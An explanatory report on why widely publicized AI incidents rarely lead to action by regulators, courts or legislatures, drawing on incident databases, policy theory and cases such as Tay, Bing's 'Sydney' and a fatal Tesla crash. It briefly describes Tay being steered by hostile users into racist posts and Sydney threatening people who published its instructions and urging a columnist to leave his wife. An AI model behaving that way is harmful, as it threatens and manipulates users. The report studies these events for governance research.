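# Why widely publicized AI incidents so often trigger no institutional response

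## What counts as an AI incident and as an institutional response

Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly become international news, but in many cases no regulator, court or legislature takes them up. In an early case, Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours users had it posting racist and antisemitic messages. Newspapers around the world carried the story. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and apologized, and there is no sign that any public authority opened an inquiry. The failure was so widely reported that lack of awareness does not explain the lack of response. The question is why a case like this does not lead to an official decision, and whether it should.

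### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive run by a non-profit, does not require an event to have done damage to count as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly or allegedly did so, and in which an AI system played an important part. The usual test is whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a safeguard then worked as intended.

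The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, such as a near miss, is a hazard. The runaway robot, which is an incident in the AIID, is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

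"Hazard" is also a broader term than "near miss". It includes dangers that have not yet come close to hurting anyone, which the AI Incident Database lists separately as "issues". One of its examples is a news story about slight changes to street signs that fool machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

Neither usage matches the one in aviation, whose records partly inspired the AIID. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that in aviation an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and where the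 border lies between an incident and a near miss. Statutes draw that border differently. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also covers some events that precede harm.

Below, "AI incident" has the broader meaning of an event in which an AI system caused, nearly caused, or allegedly caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The broader meaning is more useful for studying institutions because an authority can act on a near miss before anyone is hurt.

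### How the public databases collect cases

Three public databases supply much of the evidence on what happens after AI incidents, and all three depend mostly on the news.

The AIID takes submissions from anyone, and human editors review them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors work passively, sending in articles they have read about incidents.

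The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor identifies AI incidents and hazards automatically. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the groups that touch on AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

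The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that AIAAIC's curators select cases by hand from public sources. AIAAIC also invites submissions through a public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where it says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system fed the backlash.

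These methods affect which incidents the databases include. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The biases at each filter multiply. A shocking output from an American chatbot that goes viral will probably pass all six, while a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searched for real cases of AI systems scheming, adds that news-based collections are likely to favour incidents that are novel, emotive or built around a human story.

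That bias matters less than usual in research on publicized incidents. Timing is a bigger problem, because official action tends to come late and the databases are best at catching the first news. The OECD's monitor attaches articles to an event for four days, and a later article, such as one on a regulator's decision, is likely to enter as a separate event. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied the responses reported in 9,705 entries from all three databases, but it used only the first article linked in each entry, so it would miss a court ruling eight months later. The AIID's rules handle this better, because a later lawsuit or regulator's notice is added to the original record if somebody submits it.

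So counts from these sources can miss official responses that did happen. They can also overstate how often incidents get a response, because an investigation generates further news coverage and gives editors a solid public document to cite, making the incident more likely to enter the database. How far the two errors cancel out is unclear.

### What counts as an institutional response

"Response" has had several meanings in this literature. The AIID began tagging responses in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the term at that time covered public acknowledgements by the system's alleged developer or deployer. The database's 2026 guide covers any concrete action taken because of the incident, whether by a company, a regulator, a court or an insurer. Popchanovska and colleagues go further and include a company's denials. A figure for "incidents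 with a response" can therefore mean quite different things in different studies.

Here, an institutional response is an act by a body with public authority directed at an incident. A company's apology does not count, and a victim's lawsuit counts only once a court acts on it. A general policy announcement counts only if it is tied to the incident or to a clearly defined cluster of incidents, which is also the AIID's rule.

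The scale below is this report's own. An incident takes the highest level that it reached.

| Level | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | In an illustration from Mengesha and colleagues, the owner of the credit-scoring model eventually replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern |
| 1 | Company statement or fix only | Microsoft withdraws Tay and apologizes |
| 2 | Official inquiry | In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides |
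| 3 | Formal investigation | The US National Transportation Safety Board examines the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode, a case that Richards and colleagues discuss |
| 4 | Binding action against a party | In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Popchanovska and colleagues cite, a US federal court penalises two lawyers and their firm for a brief with non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated |
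| 5 | Change in a general rule | In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission rules that robocall law covers AI-generated voices, weeks after a fake President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary |

The scale ranks responses by how far public authorities went, not by how much good they did. A level 3 investigation can do more good than a level 4 fine. For example, the official reports on the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian were detailed enough for Macrae to identify twenty-four sources of risk, according to Richards and colleagues. Most incidents in the AIID have no such reports.

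### The path from incident to action

Seven steps have to happen for an authority to act on an incident. Someone has to detect the incident, publicize it, see it as a problem, assign it to a body, understand it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision.

The AIID's guide mentions a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, a case that illustrates the steps from an incident to an institutional response. The ambulance crew notices the obstruction and realises that no human is driving, and a local paper reports it. Readers and officials then have to see the story as one about danger to patients, though they could as easily find it funny. Next, some body has to take responsibility for the matter, such as the city, the state agency that licenses the vehicles or the national road-safety regulator. That body will need the car's logs and staff who can read them. Even once it has the facts, it may leave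 the company alone, since enforcement costs money and makes enemies. If it does decide to act, it still has to issue an order, a penalty or a rule.

Some cases skip a step. For example, when the law requires a company to report crashes, the regulator learns of them without press coverage. From outside, a case that stops at the third step looks the same as one that stops at the sixth, so the causes of inaction are hard to tell apart.

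Widespread inaction could result from modest losses at every step, with no single main cause. For example, if a publicized incident has an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five remaining steps, and the steps are independent, it has about a one in three chance of leading to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 60 percent per step, that chance falls to 8 percent. The 80 and 60 percent figures are invented for illustration.

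### Three explanations and what each predicts

Three explanations for inaction each put the main break at a different step.

The unclear-jurisdiction explanation places the breakdown at the fourth step. The event falls outside every body's legal authority, or within that of several bodies that each leave it to the others. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) made the related observation that "AI" has no administrative boundaries. McGregor used Tay as an example of a security problem, in which the AI system is the target, but one could also call it a defective product or deliberate misuse, and different agencies handle each of these. If unclear jurisdiction is the obstacle, incidents in fields with an established regulator, such as road vehicles, should draw official action much more often than equally harmful and equally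 publicized incidents involving general-purpose chatbots. Response rates should also rise once a law names the responsible body. The explanation is wrong if agencies with undisputed authority fail to act about as often as other agencies.

The second explanation, lack of expertise, concerns the fifth step, where a body has the authority and the will to act but cannot establish what happened. If this explanation is right, many incidents should stall at levels 2 and 3, with an agency opening a file and sending questions before the matter drags on or closes without findings. Action should be more common when anyone can check the failure. *Mata v. Avianca* fits, since finding out whether a cited case exists takes no knowledge of language models. It would count against this explanation if authorities ignored failures a layperson could verify, or if agencies with ample technical staff acted no more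 often than the rest.

Another explanation is the novelty frame, coverage that presents an incident as odd, funny or unprecedented rather than as a harm someone must answer for. In this case, the process breaks down at the third step. If this explanation is right, incidents covered this way will stay at level 0 or 1 even where a competent authority with suitable staff exists, and official interest will pick up if the coverage changes, for example when a bereaved family speaks out. The explanation fails if incidents covered as curiosities draw action as often as equally harmful ones covered as wrongs. Testing this is difficult because odd incidents are often also minor, so any comparison has to hold harm constant. Novel stories are also overrepresented in the databases, so many of the unanswered incidents there will look like curiosities even if framing has no effect on officials.

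None of the three covers the last two steps. A body may take a case seriously, have authority over it and understand it, but still decline to act because it lacks money or for political reasons.

Institutions can be right not to respond to an incident when the harm is trivial or the company has already repaired it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took offline within a day, is arguably an example. The AI Incident Database (AIID) deliberately sets a low threshold, so an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify as an incident. A regulator that opened a file on each of these would have little time for more serious ones.

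Richards and colleagues also mention a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. This case is harder to dismiss as needing no further response, because switching off the chatbot protects its own users but leaves open whether other health chatbots give the same advice. The claim that a problem is already fixed also tends to rest on the company's word, and Popchanovska and colleagues caution that a reported response is not proof that anyone carried it out. Near misses need to be judged by the harm that was likely, because all of them are trivial if judged by the harm done.

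## How often publicized AI incidents draw a response

Published estimates of how many AI incidents draw a response range from about 5 percent to about 71 percent, even though they all rely on the same kind of news reports. The studies define a response differently, and they mostly count what companies do. Their figures are consistent with most publicized incidents leading to no official action, but do not establish it, because none of them separates out acts by regulators, courts and legislatures.

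### The count of tagged responses

The lowest figure comes from the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues analysed a copy downloaded on 10 March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports. Editors had tagged at least one report as a response in 48 incidents, or 5 percent. Among incidents added since tagging began in 2023, the share was 5.8 percent.

The researchers read the reports on the 48 incidents and found only five official, proactive company statements of the kind the tag was meant for. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay. Another was a "field incident report" from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. A third was Google's admission that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis. In all of these cases, the company could hardly deny what had happened,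 and it promised to improve but gave no details of what it had learned.

The paper gives two totals for the tagged reports, 163 and 64. The larger one is probably right, because the paper also states that 97 percent of the tagged reports fail the definition. With five exceptions, the share that fails would be 97 percent of 163 reports but only 92 percent of 64.

Most of the tagged reports therefore contain something else. Some quote a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and these replies often shift the blame. For example, after *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher's spokesperson said an outside supplier had assured the company that humans wrote them. Other reports describe the reactions of people not responsible for the system, such as victims, parents and legislators. The editors had started tagging these reactions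 even though the definition excluded them.

This makes the 5 percent figure a poor guide to how often governments act, and it could be too high or too low. Many of the 48 tagged incidents involved no official act. But the tag was for company statements, so editors had no reason to apply it consistently to regulators' orders or court judgments, and the other 914 incidents may include untagged official acts. The sample also comes almost entirely from English-language news. If a regulator in Brazil or South Korea acts on a local incident, the database will probably miss both the incident and the action.

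The same data cannot show whether publicity helps bring about responses. The 48 incidents average about 13 reports each, compared with four or five for the rest, but this could be because an incident with more reports has more chances to include one that an editor tags. The number of reports also depends heavily on a few prolific contributors. One of them told the researchers that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing interesting, or when they run out of time.

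### Which incidents get an answer

Because of these biases, Richards and colleagues avoid general claims about AI incidents and instead compare similar cases within the database. They expected responses to be more common where everyone knows which company is responsible, but did not find this. The table uses their percentages, and the last column is calculated from the first two.

| Who built and who ran the system | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 with a tagged response | Implied response rate |
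|---|---|---|---|
| The same known party | 45% | 33% | about 4% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% | about 15% |
| All other cases | about 46% | about 38% | about 4% |

About 16 incidents involving known companies drew a response, compared with about 22 if responses were spread evenly. With so few cases, that difference could be chance. The high figure for unknown makers is less likely to be chance, since 14 of their incidents drew a response when an even spread would give four or five.

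An unknown maker cannot issue a statement, so the tagged reports behind that high figure record public reaction. About 80 percent of the incidents in this group involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The most prominent case, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, has 21 tagged reports. Richards and colleagues think the victims' lack of legal recourse drove the demand for new laws. This complicates the unclear-jurisdiction explanation, because a gap in the law may keep agencies from acting on a case but give legislators a reason to act, at least when the victims are as sympathetic as schoolchildren.

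Existing law seems to matter when the company is known. In seven incidents with tagged responses, the system had harmed its users and the same party had built and run it. Public authorities held the company to account in three of these, and their tools included existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly limited, ranging from an acknowledgement to temporarily switching off some features. Seven is a small number, given that the large technology companies alone account for 174 incidents of this type.

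The paper also reports "tentative evidence" that organisations get better responses than individual users. Its main example is Microsoft, which published a blog post when Tay harmed users but opened a formal internal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. This compares only two cases, and even the internal inquiry is level 1 on the scale above.

Two groups of incidents drew almost no response. The researchers found no responses from the large developers when another business had deployed their language model. They highlight a single response to incidents in which public bodies had used AI on people, about changes to how Detroit's police use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Some of the harms in this second group were serious. One man in Chicago spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge that rested partly on audio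 from a gunshot-detection system, before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

### Why other studies report higher figures

A different measure applied to the same database gives a figure more than ten times as high. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, impersonation, deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, and searched the reports for keywords. In 57.5 percent of the incidents, they found signs that the system had been recalled, suspended or removed, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. The keywords do not distinguish a company's own decisions from those forced by a regulator, so the figure mixes level 1 with level 4.

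They also found no evidence of a report for 82.9 percent of the incidents to which they thought the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would apply. This figure doesn't directly measure official action, because the Act dates from 2024 and many of the incidents are older, so in many cases nobody had a duty to report anything. Companies may also have reported to an authority without telling the public. Their finding on how incidents came to light is more useful. Only 24 of the 480 surfaced through internal monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings exposed the other 456. That is partly because the database is based on news, as the paper acknowledges, and companies can fix the problems they find themselves before anyone hears of them.

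The 71 percent figure comes from Popchanovska and colleagues, who define responses broadly to include apologies, announced plans, denials and fixes. They used a language model to extract responses from a single article per entry, and it found at least one in 6,902 of the 9,705 entries. A second language model checked a random sample of 100 articles and also found no response in the 26 where the first had found none. So when an entry shows no response, its article probably did not mention one.

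This study comes closest to counting official action because its classification has separate types for courts and law enforcement and for regulators and governments. These are two of nine types the researchers added to an existing scheme. Together the nine make up about 40 percent of the labels, so official acts must account for less than that. Even these two types cover more than official decisions, since the court type includes lawsuits that have only been filed. An incident that appears in all three databases can also be counted three times.

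*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) provides the most direct support for the premise. It analyzed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and found that only a few had led to legal action or corrective measures. The sample was chosen to include cases that governments were already investigating, which should have made official action look more common. Still, most of the incidents were no more than two years old when the study appeared, so some lawsuits and investigations would have had little time to produce a result.

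### How an international index scores countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, each based on several yes-or-no questions. One question under the incident-reporting indicator is whether AI incidents in the country that appear in the public databases "have received an official response or action".

The question does not ask how many incidents got a response, so the answers don't provide a response rate. A country that acted on one incident out of fifty could get the same "yes" as a country that acted on forty. The answer also has little effect on the grade, which runs from D up to S. A "yes" on this question alone gets a C, and a country can get an A with a "no" if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling specific incidents.

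By these standards, about a quarter of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements (a grade of A or S) for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. About 40 percent have them for responding to incidents and learning from them. These figures measure capacity, and a country may seldom use the procedures it has. The assessors also relied on public records and answered "no" when they found no evidence, so countries that publish little may look less active than they are.

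### Self-driving cars as a test of news-based data

If official action works, incidents should become rarer afterwards, and one might hope to see this in the databases without tracking each case. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, provide a test of that idea. They borrow from disease surveillance, where officials have to act on late and incomplete data, and propose that each type of AI incident passes through some or all of six phases:

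1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case, although cases may exist.
2. **Rare occurrence:** cases are sporadic and very few relative to how much people use the technology.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls are not yet in place.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a persistently high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
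6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are few and minor because the controls work.

An incident type can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a control stops working. Abraham and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring may be enough in the first two phases, but that the third and fourth warrant investigation. A low response rate would therefore be less worrying for a rare type of incident than for one that is spreading quickly.

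Placing an incident type in a phase requires knowing how often it happens relative to use. Unusually, this information exists for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025.

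The monthly counts from the two sources are barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The researchers also used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, and the two results agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

They then looked at 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after. None had a statistically significant effect in the news-based data. Of the eight events that they expected to reduce incidents, four coincided with a rise. One of these was the robotaxi company Cruise's suspension of operations in October 2023. The database shows an increase in incidents because news coverage surged, but official records show that Cruise's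 collisions fell to almost zero.

Official action may have worked despite the lack of significant effects. More than half of the months in the data have no incidents and none has more than four, so a comparison of two six-month windows would detect only very large effects. Another possible reason, according to Abraham and colleagues, is that companies react so quickly that the "after" window contains both the shock and the response. Uber, for instance, suspended testing within nine days of its fatal crash in 2018. Either way, a trend in news-based counts is weak evidence of whether an authority acted or whether its action worked.

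Their second case study, on 296 deepfake incidents, did find a significant drop in incidents after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. Broader government measures from 2022 to 2024, including the EU AI Act, had no measurable effect or coincided with increases. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a central operator, since a regulator can suspend a company's fleet of cars but cannot recall software that anonymous users have already copied. Richards and colleagues found the strongest demand for new laws in this same area, so public pressure may be greatest where an official response is hardest to carry out.

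### How delay distorts the counts

The self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. A few very late reports account for much of that average, since the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that half of the reports came within about 17 days. Deepfake incidents have been reported faster, with a median delay of one day since 2021. These figures cover only the time until a report appears, and an official decision usually takes longer.

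Slow decisions make recent incidents look neglected. For illustration, suppose that 20 percent of incidents eventually lead to official action, with half of those actions coming within a year, half of the remainder in the following year, and so on. Someone who counted today would find a response rate of about 6 percent for incidents from the past 12 months, 13 percent for the year before and 16 percent for the year before that. Authorities would seem to be losing interest even though they were responding as often and as quickly as before.

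Incident databases are growing quickly. The AI Incident Database had 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, so about a third of its entries were recent additions. Some of those concern old events, but others may not have had time to draw a response, so any count that treats all entries alike will probably understate how many eventually do.

The opposite bias, which arises because official action itself helps to bring incidents into the databases, raises the apparent rate among older cases.

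### What would yield a true rate

A better study would choose incidents when they first make the news, before anyone knows the outcome. For instance, it could include every incident that outlets in at least two countries covered in several languages within two weeks. It would have to exclude incidents that became news only because of a lawsuit or an investigation, since the response itself made them public.

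The researchers would rate the severity of each incident before looking at what happened next. Existing ratings are not good enough for this. Abraham and colleagues tried one from the AI Incident Database and found that it classified none of the 75 self-driving incidents as severe, even though they included fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. The rating seems to reflect effects on national security more than physical harm.

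Researchers would then search the records of regulators, courts and legislatures, because news reports alone would miss routine decisions. For each incident, they would note the highest level of response and its date. Some inquiries are confidential, so even a careful search would give only a minimum count of responses.

The follow-up would need to last for years, and three seems a reasonable minimum, with results at six months, one year and three years. In March 2025, about 17 months after the Westfield case became public, the reports in the database showed that New Jersey had committed to drafting a law, but not that it had passed one. Each incident needs the same follow-up time, or the analysis has to use the methods medical researchers apply to patients still under observation when a trial ends.

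If about 10 percent of publicized incidents draw a response, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Reliably telling a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent one would take roughly 200 incidents in each group. To learn whether publicity itself makes a difference, the study would also need similar incidents that never became news. For self-driving cars, these could come from California's collision reports, which companies have to file whether or not the press covers the collision.

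## News coverage and the framing of incidents as curiosities

Few kinds of AI failure have a reporting system like California's for collisions. Officials learn about most of the others from the news, so the way journalists cover an incident could affect whether anyone in government takes it up. Political scientists have studied the link between public attention and government action since the 1970s, using oil spills, hurricanes and school shootings rather than AI, and have found that a burst of attention often leads to no action.

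### How an event reaches the official agenda

Governments can work on only a few problems at once, and political scientists call those problems the agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor et al., 2021), a paper he co-wrote, sets out his definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or show that harm is possible, and the harm must fall mainly on one place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at nearly the same time.

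An event that meets all of these conditions is still only a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much it will change. Most disasters bring more news coverage and attention from politicians. But the agenda changes only when the government starts to consider what it could do about the failure the disaster exposed, and after many disasters it never does.

Whether an event changes policy depends largely on organised groups. Birkland's studies in the 1990s found that after an event some groups try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill law when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues,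 each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and leave less room for the other's.

Severe or widespread harm makes action more likely. So does a history of similar events, since a single event seldom leads to change by itself. Action is harder when a problem spans several policy areas, as AI problems often do. A sudden event can draw attention, but it can also let the people responsible present a preventable failure as bad luck.

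Kingdon's broader theory, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, explains why so many events lead to no policy change. Three "streams" run through politics more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, solutions that experts and advocates have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who is in power. Change becomes possible when the three come together in a "policy window". Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who invest time and money in a cause, help join the streams by arguing that their solution fits the current problem.

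These windows are short, and most close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a solution often has to exist before the event, because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch. The seven steps from an AI incident to an official decision therefore have a time limit. An agency that needs a year to work out whether it has jurisdiction may reach the right answer after political support for acting has gone.

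### Why attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the best-known account of fading attention, predates Kingdon's and describes a cycle with five stages. At first the problem alarms some experts but not the public. Then dramatic events bring "alarmed discovery" and confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is entering its second stage. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes created earlier tend to survive.

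Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle when a minority suffers from it, when its cause benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting in itself or no longer is. Chatbots fit the first two conditions well, since most users get something useful from them and few are seriously harmed. Their failures are exciting only while they are new, so the first incident of its kind can get a lot of coverage and later ones less.

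The lasting effects of a peak in attention may matter more than the peak itself. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea with 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or closed an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that they compared, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Reorganisation is a crude measure of political interest, because governments can rename an office without changing what it does, but the result supports Downs's claim that attention leaves institutions in place after it fades.

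The public may also have become harder to alarm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares a year of Google searches about each of 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public attention was significantly lower for the storms during and after the pandemic. The study attributes this to political polarisation and a flood of information and misinformation, which together weakened the power of events and of the stories told about them. With only six storms in each group, differences between the storms could explain some of the decline. Searches also measure what the public looks up rather than what officials work on.

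If people do grow numb to repeated AI incidents, that could offset the effect of accumulated experience. A tenth chatbot scandal might bore newspaper readers but convince a regulator that the first nine were part of a pattern.

### Tay and the blame on its users

The Tay incident met most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, the bot's messages targeted identifiable groups, and officials could read about it when everyone else did. Microsoft had designed Tay to sound like a young American and to learn from the people who wrote to it, and hostile users exploited that learning.

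Microsoft's head of research apologised two days after Tay's launch, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The company promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious use. But according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test five days later and had to remove it again after it posted about drugs.

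Much of the coverage treated Tay as entertainment. Postlight's *Tay, This Week's It Bot* described the bot's collapse as "web-media catnip". The essay also quoted a writer at the technology site Motherboard who asked who was in control of Tay, and one newspaper journalist called the bot AI "at its very worst". A 2016 commentary in the AI Incident Database found that most stories at least implied that Microsoft should have seen the problem coming. A surprising number still gave the impression that the company had released an innocent chatbot and Twitter users had corrupted it.

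Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) studied this question of blame in *Tay is you*. They analysed news stories from April to November 2016 using five frames common in research on political news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They found that the media struggled to say consistently who was responsible, and that the coverage was mostly simplistic, uncritical and favourable to business interests. In their view, everyone who interacted with Tay shares some responsibility, but only Microsoft has to account for what happened. Their sample starts after the first week, so it probably misses the most excitable stories.

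It is hard to name an authority that clearly should have acted over Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. US law protects most offensive speech, and Tay's users had not lost money or suffered an injury that a consumer agency could easily pursue. Tay had also denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in several European countries, but a prosecutor would have struggled to show that anyone at Microsoft intended it to.

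Birkland's account would also require an organised group to press for an official response, and no group is known to have done so. Even the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), a commentary from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, treated legal responsibility as less urgent for a social media chatbot than for an educational tool or an autonomous weapon.

### Bing's "Sydney" persona

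Microsoft had a similar embarrassment in February 2023, when it opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and became hostile or declared its love. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and it threatened people who had published its instructions.

The headlines collected by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern range from alarm to comedy. In one, the chatbot "Names Foes, Threatens Harm and Lawsuits", and in another it has a "meltdown" and is "in Its Feelings". Microsoft explained that long sessions could cause the model to give answers outside its intended tone. Ten days after the launch, the company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day, and it began relaxing the limits within a week.

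The quick response to Sydney mainly kept users away from the conditions in which the behaviour appeared. Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the patches fixed nothing fundamental. Articles and screenshots about Sydney also became training data for later models, and Gwern reports that users have since found similar personas in other companies' systems, most strikingly in an unmodified Llama 3.1 from Meta.

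As with Tay, no public authority is known to have acted on the conversations. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so the episode was closer to what the OECD calls a hazard than to a near miss. But earlier that month, Italy's data protection authority had shown that a regulator could act on a chatbot before anyone was badly hurt. It ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. A regulator could conceivably have investigated whether Bing's preview posed similar risks.

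### The 2016 Tesla crash

The first widely reported death in a car with Tesla's Autopilot switched on is a useful contrast because it involved serious harm and a regulator with clear authority. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about the crash that month. The crash became international news only at the end of June, when the agency's preliminary investigation became public, so media framing cannot explain why the agency began investigating.

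When the news broke, Tesla emphasised that this was the first known death in about 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot, and that drivers had to stay alert. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a safety defect. It concluded that the automatic braking systems of the time were not designed for traffic crossing the car's path, and reported that Tesla's crash rate fell almost 40 percent after the company installed its steering feature.

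The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order companies to change their products, reached a conclusion less favourable to Tesla in September 2017. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. But it also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

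Jack Stilgoe examined the case in *Machine Learning, Social Learning and the Governance of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) and asked who learns from such a crash. A company can use it as more data to improve its software, but better software does not settle what the technology is for, which risks are acceptable or who should control it. Society has to learn these things too, which Stilgoe calls social learning. Stilgoe also argues that "self-driving" is a misleading name, because these cars depend on many human choices and on the world around them.

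Neither federal body imposed a binding measure on Tesla over the crash, even though a person had died, the press had covered it seriously, and the regulator had undisputed authority over cars.

### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who worry about AI catastrophes hope that a smaller failure will serve as a "warning shot" and frighten governments into action before something much worse happens. Gwern uses Sydney to argue against relying on this, writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so the same event can also look like a minor bug that the company has already patched.

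Early warning signs are likely to look ridiculous. Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult, which is funny because the child is weak and will almost certainly grow up to be a decent person. Nobody has the same grounds for confidence about AI systems. Each failure without consequences makes the next one seem more normal. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a series of earlier warnings that people had incentives to ignore and that seemed harmless because nothing bad happened right away.

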